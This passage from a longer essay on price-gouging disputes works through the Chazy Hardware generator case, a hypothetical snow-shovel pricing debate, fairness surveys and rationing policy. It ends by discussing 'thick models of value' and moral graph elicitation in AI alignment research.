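Well-informed people can agree about what a seller did and still disagree about whether it was gouging, or whether that would make it wrong. R Street Institute's *New York's Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement*, which criticises the state's laws, describes how Chazy Hardware brought back 14 extra generators from an emergency trip. The store charged its ordinary markup on the generators it had sold in advance and added the whole cost of the trip to the price of the other 14. The attorney general's office sued because it thought the store should have spread that cost over all the weekend's sales.

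Suppose the trip cost $1,400 and the store sold 28 generators that weekend. Each of the last 14 buyers paid $100 towards the trip under the store's method, whereas all 28 would have paid $50 each under the state's method. The receipts can confirm both figures, but not whether people who ordered early ought to help pay for a trip made for those who came late.

R Street also points out that the other stores in town did nothing, and that Chazy Hardware would have avoided trouble if it had done nothing too. This suggests a general argument against condemning high prices in an emergency. The buyers preferred an expensive generator to none, so the store left them better off than its competitors did, and it seems odd to blame the only store that helped.

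A defender of the law could answer that a bargain can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. If a boatman refuses to rescue a drowning man unless the man signs over his house, signing benefits the man, but few people would excuse the boatman. R Street could reply that the boatman had no costs to recover, whereas the store had paid for a trip.

The snow shovels were already on the shelf, so raising their price didn't bring more to town that morning, and Bob has to defend the increase in another way. He might say that at $20 the first customers are less likely to take three shovels each, and that stores will stock more next winter if they expect to earn more after a storm. Someone who accepts this could conclude that the store wasn't gouging, or that it was but gouging is sometimes good, just as a judge might call Nina selfish without holding it against her. If a judge rules only that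 the store wasn't gouging, we can't tell whether she found the evidence against the store weak or approves of the effects of gouging.

### Asking what a named group would call it

Alice could instead claim that most adults in Toronto and Vancouver would call the increase unfair. The survey is good evidence of this for 1984 and 1985, when the interviews took place. Kahneman and colleagues say they use "fair" as shorthand for what a substantial majority of the people they studied think is fair, and they claim no moral authority for the results. A judge who thinks stores should charge whatever they like can accept the leaf, much as Williams's anthropologist can report what the villagers call gopa.

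She still has to decide whether the interviewers polled the right people and asked the right question. Alice accused the store of gouging, but the interviewers asked about unfairness. Some of the 82% may have thought that the $5 increase was unfair but too small to count as gouging.

People's answers also depend on how the case is described. In the same survey, 62% called it unfair for a company to cut wages by 7% during a recession with no inflation. Only 22% called it unfair for the company to raise wages by 5% when inflation was 12%, although workers lost about as much buying power. So Bob would want the interviewer to describe the $15 as an early-winter discount, and Alice would want her to mention the snow, though both descriptions might be accurate.

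As with "lewd", even a perfect poll would answer a different question from the one Alice and Bob began with. Kahneman and colleagues stress that people judge a new price against an earlier one because the earlier price is normal, not necessarily because it is just. People may come to accept terms they first saw as unfair. *What Makes a Price Fair?*, by Herz and Taubinsky, reports an experiment in which buyers used to high market prices were more likely than others to see high prices as fair. So if every store in town charged $20 after every storm for ten years, residents might stop calling the price unfair, even though nobody had given them a reason to change their minds.

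A poll is more useful to a store owner who wants to know how customers will react. In the survey, 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if theirs raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. The owner can act on that without deciding whether the respondents are right.

### Asking which policy is better

If Alice and Bob stop using the word "gouging", they can argue about what the store should do after the next storm. Bob thinks it should charge $20, while Alice thinks it should charge $15 and limit each customer to one shovel. Businesses sometimes ration goods instead of raising prices. During a gasoline shortage on the US West Coast in 1920, the main supplier did not change its price and limited what customers could buy, although the government had not told it to.

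Suppose 100 households want a shovel and the store has 60. At $20 it can afford to send a van for 30 more. The debate might end with these leaves:

1. At $20, 85 households would get a shovel, including 10 of the 25 poorest.
2. At $15 with a limit of one each, 60 households would get a shovel, including 15 of the 25 poorest.
3. It is better for 25 more households to get a shovel than for five more of the poorest to get one.

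The first two are predictions, and sales records from earlier storms could make them more reliable. The third is a value judgement with no thick word in it. Nobody has to understand "gouging" to answer it, and every judge can see what she is choosing between. But "better" gives her less guidance than "gouging" did, a problem that judges also faced when the OpenAI team asked them which of two answers was better. She could also consider whether an old man will have a heart attack while queuing, or whether the store will go bankrupt without the extra money. "Gouging" would have focused her on how the seller used the buyers' need.

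The new question also leaves out the store owner. Even if charging $20 was the best policy, he might have chosen it out of greed, without considering who would get a shovel. A ruling about the next storm also does little for a customer who wants an apology for last week's price.

Governments ask this kind of question when they revise a law. California also uses federal estimates of fair rent to cap the rent of homes that have no recent rent to compare with. After the Los Angeles fires, Governor Newsom found that the state needed "a careful balance" so that the caps would not keep homes off the market, and he suspended some of the caps for houses with four or more bedrooms in certain areas. He had to judge how much extra rent was worth paying to get more houses onto the market, but he didn't have to decide whether any particular landlord was gouging.

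Alice and Bob can use different approaches for different purposes. An owner who has to price shovels quickly needs a numerical limit, while a court reviewing an unusual case afterward has time to consider all the circumstances. But it's a mistake to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. For example, neither a price under $16.50 nor the fact that most people didn't mind shows that the store treated its customers fairly.

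### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems and institutions should represent what people care about with "thick models of value". They think the two usual methods leave out too much. A ranking of someone's preferences can't distinguish a person who values an evening on social media from one who can't stop scrolling. A written instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. A thick model would also record things like why people hold a value, what part it plays in their shared practices, and how it relates to their other values.

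Edelman and colleagues take the word "thick" partly from the distinction between thick and thin concepts that Williams made famous, and partly from anthropology, where a thick description of a custom includes what the custom means to the people who follow it. Williams was describing concepts, whereas *Full-Stack Alignment* calls a model thick because it holds information about reasons and social meaning and is committed to some account of what values are. A thin model can therefore contain a thick term. For example, the chatbot instruction "never help with price gouging" uses a thick term, but it is a thin model because it is unstructured text. A thick model could also represent the thin judgement that one policy is better than another by recording the reasons for it.

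Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone may begin by quoting the Bible. When asked what he would pay attention to in choosing a response, he may say that he would look for chances for her to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person in that situation would become wiser by following one such value instead of another. The researchers combine these judgements into a graph to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is another poll about a thick word, "fair", though people's acceptance of the method may matter a great deal in a democracy.

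One customer might consider whether people who have to get out today can afford a shovel, while another might consider whether more shovels will arrive by evening. If most participants thought the first consideration wiser on the morning after a storm, Alice could build a leaf from it: "The increase stopped people who had to get out that day from buying a shovel." This gives Bob more to respond to than the 82% figure does. He can ask who those people were, or argue that the participants overlooked the people who would have found the shelf empty at $15.

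The graph isn't a fifth way to debate the claim. If researchers use it to report which considerations a group thinks wisest, it is a more detailed poll, and the result still depends on whom they interviewed. If the judge uses it to help her decide whether the store was gouging, she is applying the word herself with a better list of things to look for. She also has to decide who really had to get out that day. A nurse on her way to the hospital clearly did, but a man who had run out of cigarettes might have said he did too.

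Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also distinguish unstructured text from law, which has precedents and procedures for interpreting its words. A New York court applying "unconscionably excessive" can consult the ruling on the Long Island generators, the factors in the statute and the new presumptions. A language model judging the shovel debate could read these too, if the people who set up the debate supplied them along with the word.
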